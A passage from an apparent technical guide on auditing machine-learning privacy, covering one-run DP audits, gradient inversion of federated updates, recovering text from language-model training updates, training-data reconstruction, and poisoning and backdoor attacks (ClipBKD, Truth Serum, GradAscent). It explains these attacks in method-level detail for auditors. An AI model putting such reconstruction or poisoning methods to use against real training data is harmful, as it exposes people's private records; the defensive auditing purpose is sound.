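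Suppose the baseline guesses correctly for 70% of the hospital's records and the attack for 80%. Leaving chance aside, these rates correspond to 0.85 and 1.39 on the scale of ε, a difference of about 0.5. If a better baseline could have reached 75%, the difference would be about 0.3. An auditor can't be sure of having found the best baseline, and a weak one makes the model look leakier than it is. Kazmi and colleagues therefore call their result an estimate of privacy loss, not a lower bound.

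Their estimates reached 1.28 and were higher for overfitted models, larger models and models trained with a larger ε. The method is useful for comparing models, and a participant in federated learning could use it with only its own records, but it can't be used to refute a stated guarantee.

Generating a label is much easier than generating a whole record. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, tests whether a model reveals the labels it was trained on, such as whether a user clicked on an advertisement. The company trains its model as usual. The auditor then tosses a coin for each training record and shows the attacker either the record's true label or a substitute drawn from another model's predictions. The attacker uses the trained model to guess whether the label is the true one.

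The rest of the record is the same in both cases, so the attacker can't infer the answer from differences between groups of people. The substitute labels still have to be realistic. If they are unrealistic, the attacker can spot them without using the trained model, and the audit will overstate the leak. Kalemaj and colleagues add a term to the one-run analysis to account for this error. They suggest drawing the labels from an earlier saved version of the same model, which requires no extra training.

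On CIFAR-10 and Criteo, a dataset of online advertising records, the method found about as much memorisation as audits that change the training data. But it tests for a narrower kind of leak than membership inference does. For the hospital, it would test whether the model reveals which of its training patients needed surgery, not whether it reveals who was in the training data.

### Correcting for differences between groups

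Cebere and colleagues estimate each record's propensity score, the probability that it is a member given its contents alone. They calculate this score with a classifier that doesn't use the audited model.

A simple correction assumes the worst for every record. If the propensity scores all lie between 20% and 80%, a record's contents alone can shift the odds by a factor of four, so the auditor subtracts ln 4, or 1.39, from the bound on ε. This often subtracts too much, because most records may have scores near 50%. Another method adjusts each guess separately, discarding more evidence where the groups differ more. When auditing Gaussian DP, it keeps every correct guess about a record with a score of 50%, a quarter of those at 80% and about 1% of those at 99%.

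They tested both on an algorithm with a known μ of 0.67. As they made the groups more different, the uncorrected audit's lower bound eventually exceeded the true value, while the corrected bounds stayed valid. They also obtained bounds above zero for an image model trained on CIFAR-10 and a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, using generated non-members in both cases.

Cebere and colleagues prove that no such audit is possible if the contents of the data completely reveal membership. Even when members and non-members overlap somewhat, the auditor has to estimate the propensity scores, and if the classifier misses a difference between the two groups, part of that difference will remain in the result. Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the scores and the audit data so that critics can look for differences the auditor missed, though finding none wouldn't prove that the scores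 are right.

*Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes score transport, which tries to fill in the missing comparison group. The auditor uses the available non-members to learn how attack scores depend on a record's features, then predicts the scores that records like the members would have received if the model had not trained on them. The auditor then compares these predictions with the members' actual scores.

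This can fail in two ways. Non-members with the same features may score differently in the two populations, because the features leave out something that affects the score. Or some kinds of members may have no counterpart among the non-members, so the auditor has to extrapolate. If the hospital's training patients were aged 40 to 80 and its non-members 20 to 60, the hospital would have no direct evidence about how non-members over 60 score.

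Yang and colleagues estimate this error by testing the extrapolation on non-members, whose real scores they know. The hospital's auditors could learn from patients aged 20 to 40, predict the scores of those aged 40 to 60, and measure how much the prediction errors inflate the audit. They would repeat this over different distances, estimate the error at the actual distance between the groups, and subtract it from the bound on μ. In tests on images and text, the correction made the results more stable, and the bounds were higher than those from competing methods. The correction assumes that errors outside the observed range grow as they do inside it. If patients over 60 differ in some new way, the bound could be too high.

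The hospital controls its own training, so it has little reason to rely on these assumptions. It can decide by coin toss which canaries to include in the training data, or at least hold out randomly chosen patients. Audits that don't change training are mainly for auditors who arrive after the model has been trained.

| Method | Training runs of the audited model | Changes to the training data | What the result licenses |
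|---|---|---|---|
| Many-run test | Hundreds or thousands | One record, present in half the runs | A lower bound on ε that can approach the true value with the right record and attack |
| One-run audit (Steinke and colleagues) | One | A random half of the canaries added | A valid lower bound on ε, often far too low |
| One-run audit with f-DP (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | One | A random half of the canaries added | Rejection of a claimed privacy curve, usually with a higher bound |
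| PANORAMIA (Kazmi and colleagues) | No extra runs | None | Comparisons between models, but no lower bound on ε |
| Label audit (Kalemaj and colleagues) | No extra runs if an earlier version exists | None | A lower bound on leakage of labels, if the substitutes are realistic |
| Propensity correction (Cebere and colleagues) | No extra runs | None | A lower bound, if the groups overlap and the scores don't understate their differences |
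| Score transport (Yang and colleagues) | No extra runs | None | A lower bound on μ, if the estimated correction covers the prediction error |

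## What can simulated attackers reconstruct?

Simulated attackers can sometimes recover recognisable images and word-for-word sentences from the updates sent during federated learning. Recovering records from a finished model is usually harder, unless the model generates text or the attacker already knows nearly all of the training data.

A reconstruction attacker wants to learn a person's details, which the insurer in the earlier example already had. The attacker could be the company running the ten hospitals' server or anyone who gets the released model.

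### Working backwards from an update

The server knows the shared model, so the only unknown behind a participant's update is its private data. Gradient inversion searches for data that would have produced the same update:

1. The attacker makes up a record and a label, such as an image of random noise.
2. The attacker calculates the gradient that the shared model would produce for them.
3. The attacker measures how far this gradient is from the one the participant sent.
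4. The attacker changes the made-up record slightly to reduce that distance, then returns to step 2.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced this method, which is the DLG option in FederatedScope. If g is the gradient received and ∇L(x, y) is the gradient for a made-up record x with label y, the attacker looks for

the x and y that minimise ‖∇L(x, y) − g‖².

For some models, the attacker doesn't need to search at all. Suppose the hospitals train a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability p that the patient will need surgery. Let y be 1 if the patient needed surgery and 0 if not. The gradients for the bias b and for the weight wⱼ of feature xⱼ are

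∂L/∂b = p − y and ∂L/∂wⱼ = (p − y) · xⱼ.

Dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient therefore gives xⱼ exactly.

For example, suppose the model gives a 20% chance of surgery to a patient who didn't need it, so the bias gradient is 0.2. If the gradients for age and blood pressure are 14 and 30, the patient is 14 / 0.2 = 70 years old, with a blood pressure of 30 / 0.2 = 150. The division fails only if the bias gradient is zero. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved that a single input to a neural network can be recovered in the same way if the network has a fully connected layer with a bias, preceded only by other fully connected layers. In a fully connected layer, each output depends on every input.

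This method fails when the batch includes a second patient. Suppose she is 40, has a blood pressure of 120, didn't need surgery either, and got a prediction of 30%. Her gradients are 12, 36 and 0.3. The server receives only the average of the two patients' gradients, so the division gives an age of 52 and a blood pressure of 132, which match neither patient.

### From single images to realistic training

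Zhu and colleagues recovered images almost perfectly, but only from batches of up to eight, with each image at most 64 by 64 pixels. They attacked networks with random starting weights and replaced parts of the networks to make the search easier. The same kind of search failed completely when Geiping and colleagues tried it on a trained network of a more realistic design.

Geiping and colleagues changed the attack to compare only the direction of the gradients, because their length mostly reflects how far training has progressed, and to favour images in which neighbouring pixels are similar. With these changes, they reconstructed recognisable photographs from trained networks and could still recover several images from a batch of 100. Success varied greatly between images. Two photographs of a fish came out clearly, but the reconstruction of a black swan revealed almost nothing.

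According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), attackers have since used generative models to supply realistic detail, combined leaks from several rounds, and extended their attacks to larger batches and text. FederatedScope's documentation lists DLG, a variant of DLG, and Geiping and colleagues' method as its reconstruction attacks, so an auditor who uses only these is testing against attacks from 2019 and 2020.

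Several features of ordinary training make the search harder. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, derived a limit on the attacker's error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixel values. Their proof assumes the search has a single smooth valley, which real networks don't have, but their experiments showed the same trend. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, found that updates from early training rounds reveal more than later ones, so an audit that attacks only a nearly finished model could miss the worst leaks.

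The evidence is mixed on whether shared labels make a batch harder to attack. Guo and colleagues found that batches in which many images share a label are harder to attack, because the images' gradients look alike. But Wei and colleagues report that attackers can recover whole batches of 16 faces or digits when the batch contains only one or two classes. The hospitals' auditors should therefore use batches with the same mix of outcomes as the hospitals' real data.

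Participants usually take several training steps before sending an update. The weights change after each step, so the update combines gradients from intermediate models that the server never saw. Guo and colleagues found that this alone gave considerable protection against searches like DLG. They also studied dishonest servers that alter the model so its gradients expose the data. Such attacks work much better, but participants can detect them by checking the model they receive.

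Secure aggregation in effect turns all the participants' data into one large batch. Until recently, that seemed enough to prevent anyone from recovering exact text.

### Recovering text from an averaged update

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ordinary participant who follows the protocol can recover up to 80.2% of the other participants' sentences from an average of their updates. The attack uses only the shared models that every participant receives, so secure aggregation wouldn't stop it.

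The attacker knows the model before and after one round, the learning rate, the number of participants and its own data. From these it works out the average gradient of everyone else, then proceeds as follows:

1. It looks at the model's embedding table, which has one row of weights for each token. In some models, only the tokens in the training text have non-zero gradients, so the table shows which tokens the others used.
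2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, one token at a time, preferring tokens that fit both the gradient and normal language.
3. It calculates the gradient that each candidate would have produced, and accepts the candidate only if that gradient appears in the average at a consistent strength.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences and searches what is left, until it finds nothing new.

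In a test on Pythia-160M, a small language model, four participants each trained on 32 sentences from film reviews. The attack recovered 51 of the 128 sentences on the first pass and another 49 after subtracting gradients. It also recovered 123 of 128 sentences from Enron emails and 117 of 128 from medical papers. The emails included a home address and a note about a doctor's appointment.

The 80.2% figure refers to updates with four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Earlier attacks break down when the number of tokens reaches that dimension. Only one of the listed experiments has a ratio of four. In it, 16 participants trained GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using 64 sentences each, with at most 16 tokens per sentence. Shrikanth and colleagues counted a sentence as recovered only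 if every token was correct and in the right order.

This is a serious result for federated training of language models, but it has limits. The full attack works only on models in which two parts of each layer run in parallel, such as GPT-J and Pythia, which are both several years old. On GPT-2, which lacks this design, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences across all the tests, and 38 of them were correct. It found none when there were 512 sentences. Even on the designs that suit the attack, recovery falls towards zero as participants contribute more text. Shrikanth and colleagues claim 100% precision, meaning that every accepted sentence is real, but precision fell to 67% on emails cut off at 96 tokens.

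The number of local steps made no difference in any of the 20 settings tested, which seems to contradict Guo and colleagues. One possible explanation is that small steps barely change the weights, so the update stays close to a single large gradient. The two studies also used different attacks on different kinds of data, so a developer can't assume that local steps will protect text just because they protected images.

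### Why a little noise can mislead an auditor

In Shrikanth and colleagues' test, every level of added noise reduced exact recovery to zero. This may be due more to a weakness in the attack than to protection from the noise, because an attack that relies on exact algebraic checks can fail after a tiny disturbance even though most of the information is still there.

Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *TIGER* with two attacks on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The older attack, DAGER, tests whether each possible token fits the gradient exactly. TIGER gradually adjusts its guess to fit the gradient as closely as possible. The table shows the overlap between the recovered and original tokens, ignoring order. Each passage had 16 tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to every number in the gradient.

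| Passages in the batch | Attack | No noise | σ = 0.00001 | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAGER | 93.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | TIGER | 98.8% | 97.4% | 94.1% | 71.1% |
| 8 | DAGER | 85.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | TIGER | 92.2% | 83.9% | 27.8% | 19.4% |

An auditor using only DAGER would have concluded that the smallest amount of noise solved the problem. Storing the gradients with fewer digits also reduced DAGER's score to zero, but TIGER's fell only from 99% to 95% on batches of four.

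Adding more noise might not reduce accuracy much. In Kalikman and colleagues' test, the model's accuracy hardly changed until σ exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level at which they tried the attack. But the loss of accuracy depends on the model and the task. When Zhu and colleagues added enough noise to stop their attack on an image classifier, its accuracy fell from 76% to 45%. Noise of a fixed size also gives no DP guarantee without clipping.

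### Attacking the finished model

An attacker who has only the finished model sees the combined result of thousands of updates. If the model generates text, the attacker can try to make it output its training data. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) describes two forms of this attack. In the first, the attacker knows the start of a document and prompts the model to continue it, hoping to obtain something like a credit card number. The PrivacyGuard test on Enron emails used this form. In the second, the attacker generates large amounts of text without a target and looks for passages that the model may have memorised. An auditor can check these passages against the training data.

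The hospital's model only predicts surgery, so it can't output a patient's record. To find out whether such models store records at all, Balle and colleagues gave the attacker as much help as possible. Their "informed adversary" knows every training record except one, as DP assumes, and also has the training method and the final weights. A defence that works against this attacker also works against weaker ones.

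For logistic regression, this attacker can recover the missing record exactly, whether or not the model overfits. When training has fully converged, the gradients of all the records add up to zero. Suppose the attacker calculates the gradients of the 1,999 known patients and gets totals of −14 for age, −30 for blood pressure and −0.2 for the bias. The missing patient's gradients must then be 14, 30 and 0.2, and the same division as before gives an age of 70 and a blood pressure of 150.

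Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained another network to do the reconstruction. They took the known records, added one substitute record and trained a shadow model, then repeated this thousands of times with different substitutes. The reconstruction network learned to predict the substitute record from the shadow model's weights. They then gave it the real model's weights.

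On CIFAR-10 photographs, the reconstructions had an average squared error of 0.005 per pixel value, compared with 0.029 for the most similar image the attacker already had. The attack still worked when the training set contained 50,000 other images, and the models showed little overfitting. On handwritten digits, the attacker needed about 8,000 shadow models for its reconstructions to be more accurate than the most similar image it already had.

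The attack failed when the attacker didn't know the model's random starting weights. Training 500 shadow models for each substitute digit, all with different starting weights, didn't help. A hospital therefore has some protection against this attack if it trains from secret random weights, but not if it fine-tunes a public model, because the starting weights are then public.

### Why a large epsilon can still prevent reconstruction

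Balle and colleagues found that DP training stopped their attack even at values of ε far too large to rule out membership inference. This could mean the attack was weak, but there is also a mathematical reason.

Let κ be the attacker's chance of guessing the record correctly without seeing the model. If the record was not in the training data, the model can't help, so the chance stays at κ or below. Under DP with a δ of zero, adding the record can multiply that chance by at most e^ε, so

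chance of reconstruction ≤ κ · e^ε.

At ε = 8, this bound does not limit an attacker who has narrowed the record down to two possibilities, but it leaves an attacker choosing among a trillion possibilities almost no chance of guessing correctly.

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, derived a tighter limit from the noise that DP-SGD adds. The chance of reconstruction can't exceed the highest true positive rate that a membership attacker could reach at a false positive rate of κ. If every training step uses all the records, DP-SGD follows the Gaussian DP curve, and the limit is

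Φ( Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ ).

At a δ of 0.00001, an ε of 1 corresponds to a μ of about 0.27, and an ε of 8 to about 1.67. The formula then gives these limits:

| Equally likely candidates | Chance without the model | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 61% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 16% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 0.1% |

An attacker choosing between two candidates is in much the same position as a membership attacker, and ε = 8 offers little protection. But an attacker trying to recover four unknown digits on a car's number plate, an example from Hayes and colleagues, has 10,000 candidates and can succeed at most 2% of the time.

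Real medical details are easier to guess than random digits. Twenty yes-or-no test results have about a million possible combinations, but some are much more likely than others because test results tend to go together. If an attacker who knows a patient's age and diagnosis could guess all twenty correctly 10% of the time, the limit at ε = 8 would be 65%. To use these limits, a developer has to estimate what attackers already know, and underestimating it will make the model look safer than it is.

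Hayes and colleagues also built an attack to test whether their limit was realistic. The attacker sees every noisy gradient, subtracts the contributions of the known records, and chooses the candidate whose gradients best match what remains. With ten candidates on CIFAR-10, the attack came very close to the limit, so nobody could prove a much lower limit for that attacker. The risk may be lower for an attacker who sees only the final model.

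They also found that models with the same ε can have different reconstruction risks. At ε = 4 with ten candidates, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time when each step used 1% of the records, and 32% when it used 99%. A developer who is mainly worried about reconstruction should therefore calculate that risk directly. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) gives a procedure for calculating a minimum for the attacker's error from the noise and sampling rate of each training run. A developer can also run it in reverse to choose the noise.

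Accepting a larger ε makes sense for a social network whose membership is public but whose messages are private. It doesn't help the hospital much, because a patient's presence in its training data reveals their diagnosis.

### Scoring a reconstruction

The same attack can look harmless or highly effective depending on how success is measured. DAGER recovered no sentences exactly in Shrikanth and colleagues' experiments, even from small batches, but scored 94% in Kalikman and colleagues' test. One reason is that DAGER can't recover the last token of a sentence. Shrikanth and colleagues counted a sentence missing that token as a failure, while Kalikman and colleagues left the token out of the score.

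Exact match is easy to interpret, but it ignores near misses. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the recovered text into the original, so a sentence with one wrong letter counts as a close match. But it treats all errors alike. A recovered patient letter with one wrong digit in the phone number could get a similar score to one with the wrong diagnosis, though the first would reveal far more about the patient's health.

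Image scores have the same problem. Squared error compares images pixel by pixel, while measures such as SSIM and LPIPS are designed to reflect how similar images look to people. Geiping and colleagues found that reconstructions from a trained network looked better than those from an untrained one, despite worse pixel scores. Balle and colleagues point out that a readable number plate can violate someone's privacy even if the rest of the picture is wrong. An auditor should decide before the test which details would cause harm and score those separately.

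Whatever the measure, the auditor needs to know how well an attacker could do from general knowledge alone. Balle and colleagues' comparison with the most similar known image provides this baseline. Without it, a convincing picture can be misleading. When Balle and colleagues trained models with strong DP, their attack still produced realistic digits, but the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues similarly found that some attacks using pre-trained image generators produce sharp pictures that share only the general content of the originals.

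Reconstructed text will always overlap somewhat with the original because all passages share common words. In another test by Kalikman and colleagues, on a different model, an older attack scored 18.5% on batches of eight passages without noise and 19.1% with noise. Since the noise barely changed the score, much of it was probably due to chance. TIGER's 19.4% at the highest noise level may therefore reflect little real recovery, although its 71% for a single passage clearly reflects substantial recovery.

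Exact matches also need a comparison, because a language model might write a common sentence without using the update. One sentence that Shrikanth and colleagues recovered is a standard email confidentiality notice, and Pythia had probably seen the Enron emails before the experiment. But when the researchers removed the part of the attack that compares candidate sentences with the gradient, it recovered none of the 128 film-review sentences, so the model's general knowledge can't explain the full attack's recoveries from that set. An auditor testing a finished language model can run a similar check by giving the same prompts to a model that wasn't trained on the documents.

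## What does poisoning add to a privacy audit?

An auditor who poisons the training data can measure leaks that ordinary attacks miss and find out whether an outsider could make other people's records easier to identify. Poisoning can also change how a model behaves, but a privacy audit is a poor test of that.

### Records that survive clipping

To audit DP-SGD, Jagielski and colleagues needed a training record whose presence would be easy to detect from the finished model. They first tried a standard backdoor attack, in which they put a small white square in the corner of some training images, gave those images the wrong label, and checked whether the model had learned to react to the square. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, this attack never demonstrated an ε above 0.11, even against models trained with clipping but no noise.

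The standard backdoor fails because it depends on large gradients. In logistic regression, a record's gradient is its list of features multiplied by the model's error on it. Doubling the error therefore halves the number of poisoned records an attacker needs, but clipping removes this advantage if the gradient is already over the threshold.

Jagielski and colleagues therefore worked on the gradient's direction instead of its size. Their attack, called ClipBKD, has four steps:

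1. Find the direction in which the real records vary least, using a standard method called singular value decomposition.
2. Create a record that points in this direction and is about as long as the real ones.
3. Give it the label that the model considers least likely.
4. Replace k real records with copies of it.

Suppose two blood measurements in the hospital's data nearly always rise and fall together. Real patients' records then rarely push the model to treat the two differently, but an invented record with one very high value and one very low value does. The effect stays visible after clipping because little else moves the model in the same direction.

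Using k copies of the record makes it easier to detect, but differential privacy allows k records to have more influence than one, so the auditor divides the measured ε by k. Jagielski and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight copies and reported the best result. Each result had 99% confidence, so the best of the four has slightly less.

The experiments used logistic regression and small neural networks on three tasks: telling T-shirts from trousers in Fashion-MNIST, telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, and sorting the shoppers in Purchase-100 into groups. The table shows the measured ε for the neural networks at a clipping threshold of 1.

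| Proved ε | Fashion-MNIST, same starting weights in every run | Fashion-MNIST, random starting weights | Purchase-100, random starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| No guarantee | 4.54 | 0.42 | 3.08 |

In a separate comparison on Purchase-100, where the proved ε was 4, ClipBKD gave a lower bound of 0.46 on ε, while a membership attack on ordinary records gave only 0.04. On CIFAR-10, the standard backdoor never gave a lower bound above zero.

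Even ClipBKD's best results were less than a quarter of the proved values. Later attacks that insert gradients closed much of this gap, but they need access to the training process. Poisoned records show what an attacker who can only contribute data could do.

The measured ε also depended on the clipping threshold. With random starting weights and a proved ε of 8, the measured ε on Fashion-MNIST was 0.07 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.53 at a threshold of 2. The proved ε is the same in both cases because DP-SGD adds noise in proportion to the threshold. All the models were 96% to 98% accurate on their training data, so a developer comparing only proved ε and accuracy would have seen no reason to prefer the lower threshold.

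### Choosing the poison for the model

ClipBKD works less well on data that vary about equally in every direction. Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022), in *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, designed separate attacks for three simpler kinds of model, any of which a hospital might use instead of a neural network:

- **Logistic regression.** They used an influence function, which estimates how far one record moves the model's weights. Starting from an ordinary record, the attack adjusts the features step by step to increase that estimate, while keeping the record within the size limit that the DP proof assumes.
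- **Naive Bayes.** This model stores how common each outcome is, along with the average and spread of each feature for each outcome. The attack takes a record with extreme values and switches its outcome, which changes all of these figures at once.
- **Random forest.** In the DP version, each tree splits the data at random, so a record can affect only the label of the group it lands in. The attack switches the label of the record that is least like the others, because it is likely to be almost alone in its group.

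For DP-SGD, they used ClipBKD and another existing attack.

Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell poisoned models from clean ones using information such as all of a model's weights, whereas Jagielski and colleagues had reduced each trained model to a single score. For the simpler models, training the classifier took 10,000 training runs on each dataset, plus another 10,000 to measure the result, which is practical only because such models train quickly.

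On six small datasets, including census, credit and breast cancer records, some results were within a factor of two of the highest ε the audit could have detected. Extra copies of the poisoned record helped when the claimed ε was small. When the claimed ε was large, one copy was already easy to detect, so using more and dividing by the number of copies only weakened the result.

The audits also found a serious fault in the naive Bayes model of diffprivlib, IBM's DP library. The model added noise to the number of training records with each outcome, but forced the noisy counts to add up to the exact size of the dataset. Someone who knew that the hospital had either 2,000 or 2,001 patients could add up the counts and learn whether the last patient was included. Lu and colleagues detected this leak at every claimed ε.

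### Making someone else's record stand out

The audits so far measured how much a model reveals about the poisoned records themselves. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) used poisoning to expose other people's records.

To infer membership, an attacker needs the target's own record to make as much difference to the model as possible. Adding many correct copies of that record makes membership harder to infer, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the target's own record was in the data.

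Suppose a model predicts whether a patient needs surgery by a majority vote of the five most similar training records. An attacker wants to know whether a certain patient, who did need surgery, is in the data. The attacker adds two copies of her record labelled "surgery", two labelled "no surgery", and one nearly identical record labelled "no surgery". If her real record is in the data, it votes with the four copies, and the result is three to two for surgery. If it isn't, the nearly identical record casts the fifth vote, and the result is three to two against. The attacker can therefore tell whether she is in the data from a single query to the model.

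A similar attack works on neural networks, although they don't count votes. The attacker adds several copies of the target's record to the training data, all with the same wrong label. The model learns that label, so the real record looks like an outlier. If the real record is also in the training data, it noticeably shifts the model's prediction back towards the right label.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack. On 250 randomly chosen photographs, LiRA alone identified 7% of training-set members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Adding eight mislabelled copies of each photograph to the training set raised this to 59%. At the threshold that identified half of the members, the false positive rate was 24% without poisoning and 0.05% with it.

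Poisoning can make it easier to tell whether a model trained on a particular example. In a test with a photograph of a ship, models trained without poisoning gave the correct label a probability of at least 99.98%, whether or not they had trained on the photograph. Adding 16 mislabelled copies to the training data lowered the probability to between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had trained on the correctly labelled original, and to at most 2.4% for the others, so any probability above 2.4% showed that a model had trained on the original.

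Poisoning mattered most for the records that had seemed safest. Among the 5% of photographs that were hardest to identify without poisoning, four mislabelled copies raised the true positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. The rate for the most exposed 5% was already 73%, so it had less room to rise. The hospital may measure each patient's risk on clean data and find that most patients are safe, but it can rely on that result only if outsiders can't add records.

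The attack also takes little compute because it doesn't need shadow models. With 16 copies, a single confidence threshold for all records identified 43% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. The attacker didn't need an exact copy of the target either. Using a similar-looking image instead reduced the true positive rate by a factor of less than 1.6.

The attacker has to know roughly what the target's record looks like before training starts. Tramèr and colleagues also made no attempt to hide the poison, so a hospital that holds all its data in one place could probably find eight near-identical records with the wrong label. A server in federated learning can't check for them because it has no access to the participants' data.

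An attacker who contributes half of the training data can increase the privacy risk to everyone else's records at once. Tramèr and colleagues imagined two hospitals that train a model together using cryptography that hides their data from each other. When one hospital maliciously gave all its records the same label, the share of the other's records that LiRA identified as training data at a 0.1% false positive rate rose from 9% to 16%. The cryptography worked as intended, but it doesn't restrict what data a participant contributes.

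Poisoning can also help extract information. Tramèr and colleagues hid random six-digit numbers in the training text of small language models. Their attack normally needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find a number, but only 230 when the attacker chose the text before it and added 64 copies of that text followed by zeros. The model learned to predict zeros, so the real number had more influence on its predictions.

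### Which protections hold up

Differential privacy still holds when other records are poisoned, because its definition covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record. Let D contain the records of the hospital's other patients and all of the attacker's records, and let D′ be D plus the target's record. D and D′ differ only in that record, so the guarantee limits its effect as usual.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, an attacker with a 0.1% false positive rate can identify at most about 0.3% of members, no matter how much poison is in the data. But at ε = 8, even a 59% true positive rate would be consistent with the guarantee. A developer who defends such a large ε by arguing that real attackers are weak should include poisoning in the audit, because an attacker who can add a few records to the training data is closer to the worst case in the proof.

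A protection without a proof can look effective against one attack and fail against another. Tramèr and colleagues tested loss clipping, which limits how much any one record's loss can affect training. A moderate limit greatly weakened the attack that uses mislabelled copies, but LiRA without poisoning still worked nearly as well as before, and the attack that mislabels half of the data was unaffected.

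Under a much stricter limit, ordinary LiRA did little better than guessing, and a developer who ran only that test might have approved the model. Poisoning still made the attack up to three times as successful at low false positive rates. The strict limit also lowered accuracy from 91% to 87%.

### Malicious participants in federated learning

A participant in federated learning can poison the shared model directly and then watch how other participants respond. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, introduced the membership attack that FederatedScope offers under the name GradAscent. The attacker reverses the usual training step for the target record x, with a step size γ, so that the loss on x rises:

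W ← W + γ · ∂L(x)/∂W.

The attacker sends these weights to the server, and the averaged model becomes worse at predicting x. If another participant has x in its data, its next round of training sharply reduces the loss on x, whereas the loss changes more gradually if nobody has x.

Nasr and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100. Their attack used a separate neural network to predict whether an example was in the target model's training data, based on that model's gradients and outputs. Half of the examples were members of the training data, so random guessing would be right half of the time.

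| Attacker | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participant who only observes | 72.2% |
| Participant who raises the loss on target records | 76.7% |
| Server that only observes | 79.2% |
| Server that raises the loss on target records | 82.1% |
| Server that also isolates one participant from the others | 87.3% |

Observing alone revealed most of the leak. Interfering helped, but the gain was much smaller than in *Truth Serum*, though these figures are average accuracy and can't be compared directly with true positive rates at a low false positive rate.

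A participant can also draw out what a whole class of data looks like. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes an attacker who wants to see Alice's face, but only the victim's phone has pictures of her. The attacker trains a generator to make images that the shared model recognises as Alice, then labels these images "Eve" and trains on them. For the shared model to keep recognising Alice, training on the victim's phone has to add detail that distinguishes her real face from the imitations. The attacker uses this detail to improve the generator, and the process repeats every round.

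The harm depends on the class. If the class contains only one person's photographs, the attack may produce a recognisable portrait. When Hitaj and colleagues targeted a class of about 6,000 horse pictures, they got generic horses. In the hospitals' model, the attack would probably produce the profile of a typical patient who needs surgery, which is roughly what the model is meant to learn. The claim by Hitaj and colleagues that federated learning is "fundamentally broken" is therefore too strong as a general conclusion.

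The attack works without violating record-level differential privacy, which limits how much one photograph can change the model. The phone may hold hundreds of photographs of Alice, and the model can learn her face from all of them together. A guarantee for everything one user contributes would cover this case. Secure aggregation wouldn't help, because the attacker needs only the shared model.

### When people choose their own epsilon

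Some DP systems let each person choose their own ε, but other people's choices can increase that person's risk. In *Your Privacy Depends on Others*, Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) studied a version that gives people stronger protection by using their records less often in training.

The problem arises because the system keeps the average batch size fixed. Suppose each batch must contain 10% of all records on average. If half of the people choose a strict ε and the system samples their records at a rate of 2%, it has to sample everyone else's at 18%. It then sets the noise so that each person's ε and δ still hold.

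One pair of ε and δ is only one point on an algorithm's privacy curve, so two algorithms can share that point and still differ in how well an attacker can do at other error rates. In one calculation by Kaiser and colleagues, a person had the same stated guarantee throughout, with an ε of 8, but the largest possible gap between an attacker's true and false positive rates ranged from 15 to 40 percentage points, depending on what other people had chosen.

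Participants could exploit this by agreeing to choose very strict settings, which would make the system use their target's record more often. Whoever runs the training could do the same by assigning strict settings to everyone but the target. Kaiser and colleagues tested the second attack on 1,000 records from a dataset of credit card customers. When they lowered everyone else's ε from 32 to 4 and kept the target's at 32, membership became easier to infer for 62% of the targets.

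These conditions favoured the attack. An ε of 32 is very weak protection, and the researchers chose an extremely small δ to make the effect easier to measure. They didn't test colluding participants, although their other results suggest that a group holding 20% of the data could have a noticeable effect.

Giving each person a different clipping threshold, instead of a different sampling rate, largely avoids the problem, but earlier work found that it produces less accurate models. Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number to the guarantee to limit how far a person's privacy curve can differ from that of an ordinary DP algorithm with the same ε and δ. Until systems offer a similar limit, an auditor should repeat the test with different mixtures of privacy choices, including one in which almost everyone except the target chooses strict privacy.

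### Why DP does little against sabotage

Some attackers want to change what a model does and don't care about anyone's data. For example, someone could plant a backdoor in the hospital's model so that it predicts "no surgery" for any patient whose record contains a certain code.

DP does limit such attacks, because a model that no single record can change very much is also hard to sabotage with a single record. But the limit weakens quickly as the attacker adds more records. Let p be the probability that training on clean data happens to produce a model with the unwanted behaviour. Replacing one record can raise this probability to at most e^ε · p, if δ is zero. Replacing a second can multiply the result by e^ε again. After k replacements, the limit is

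e^(kε) · p.

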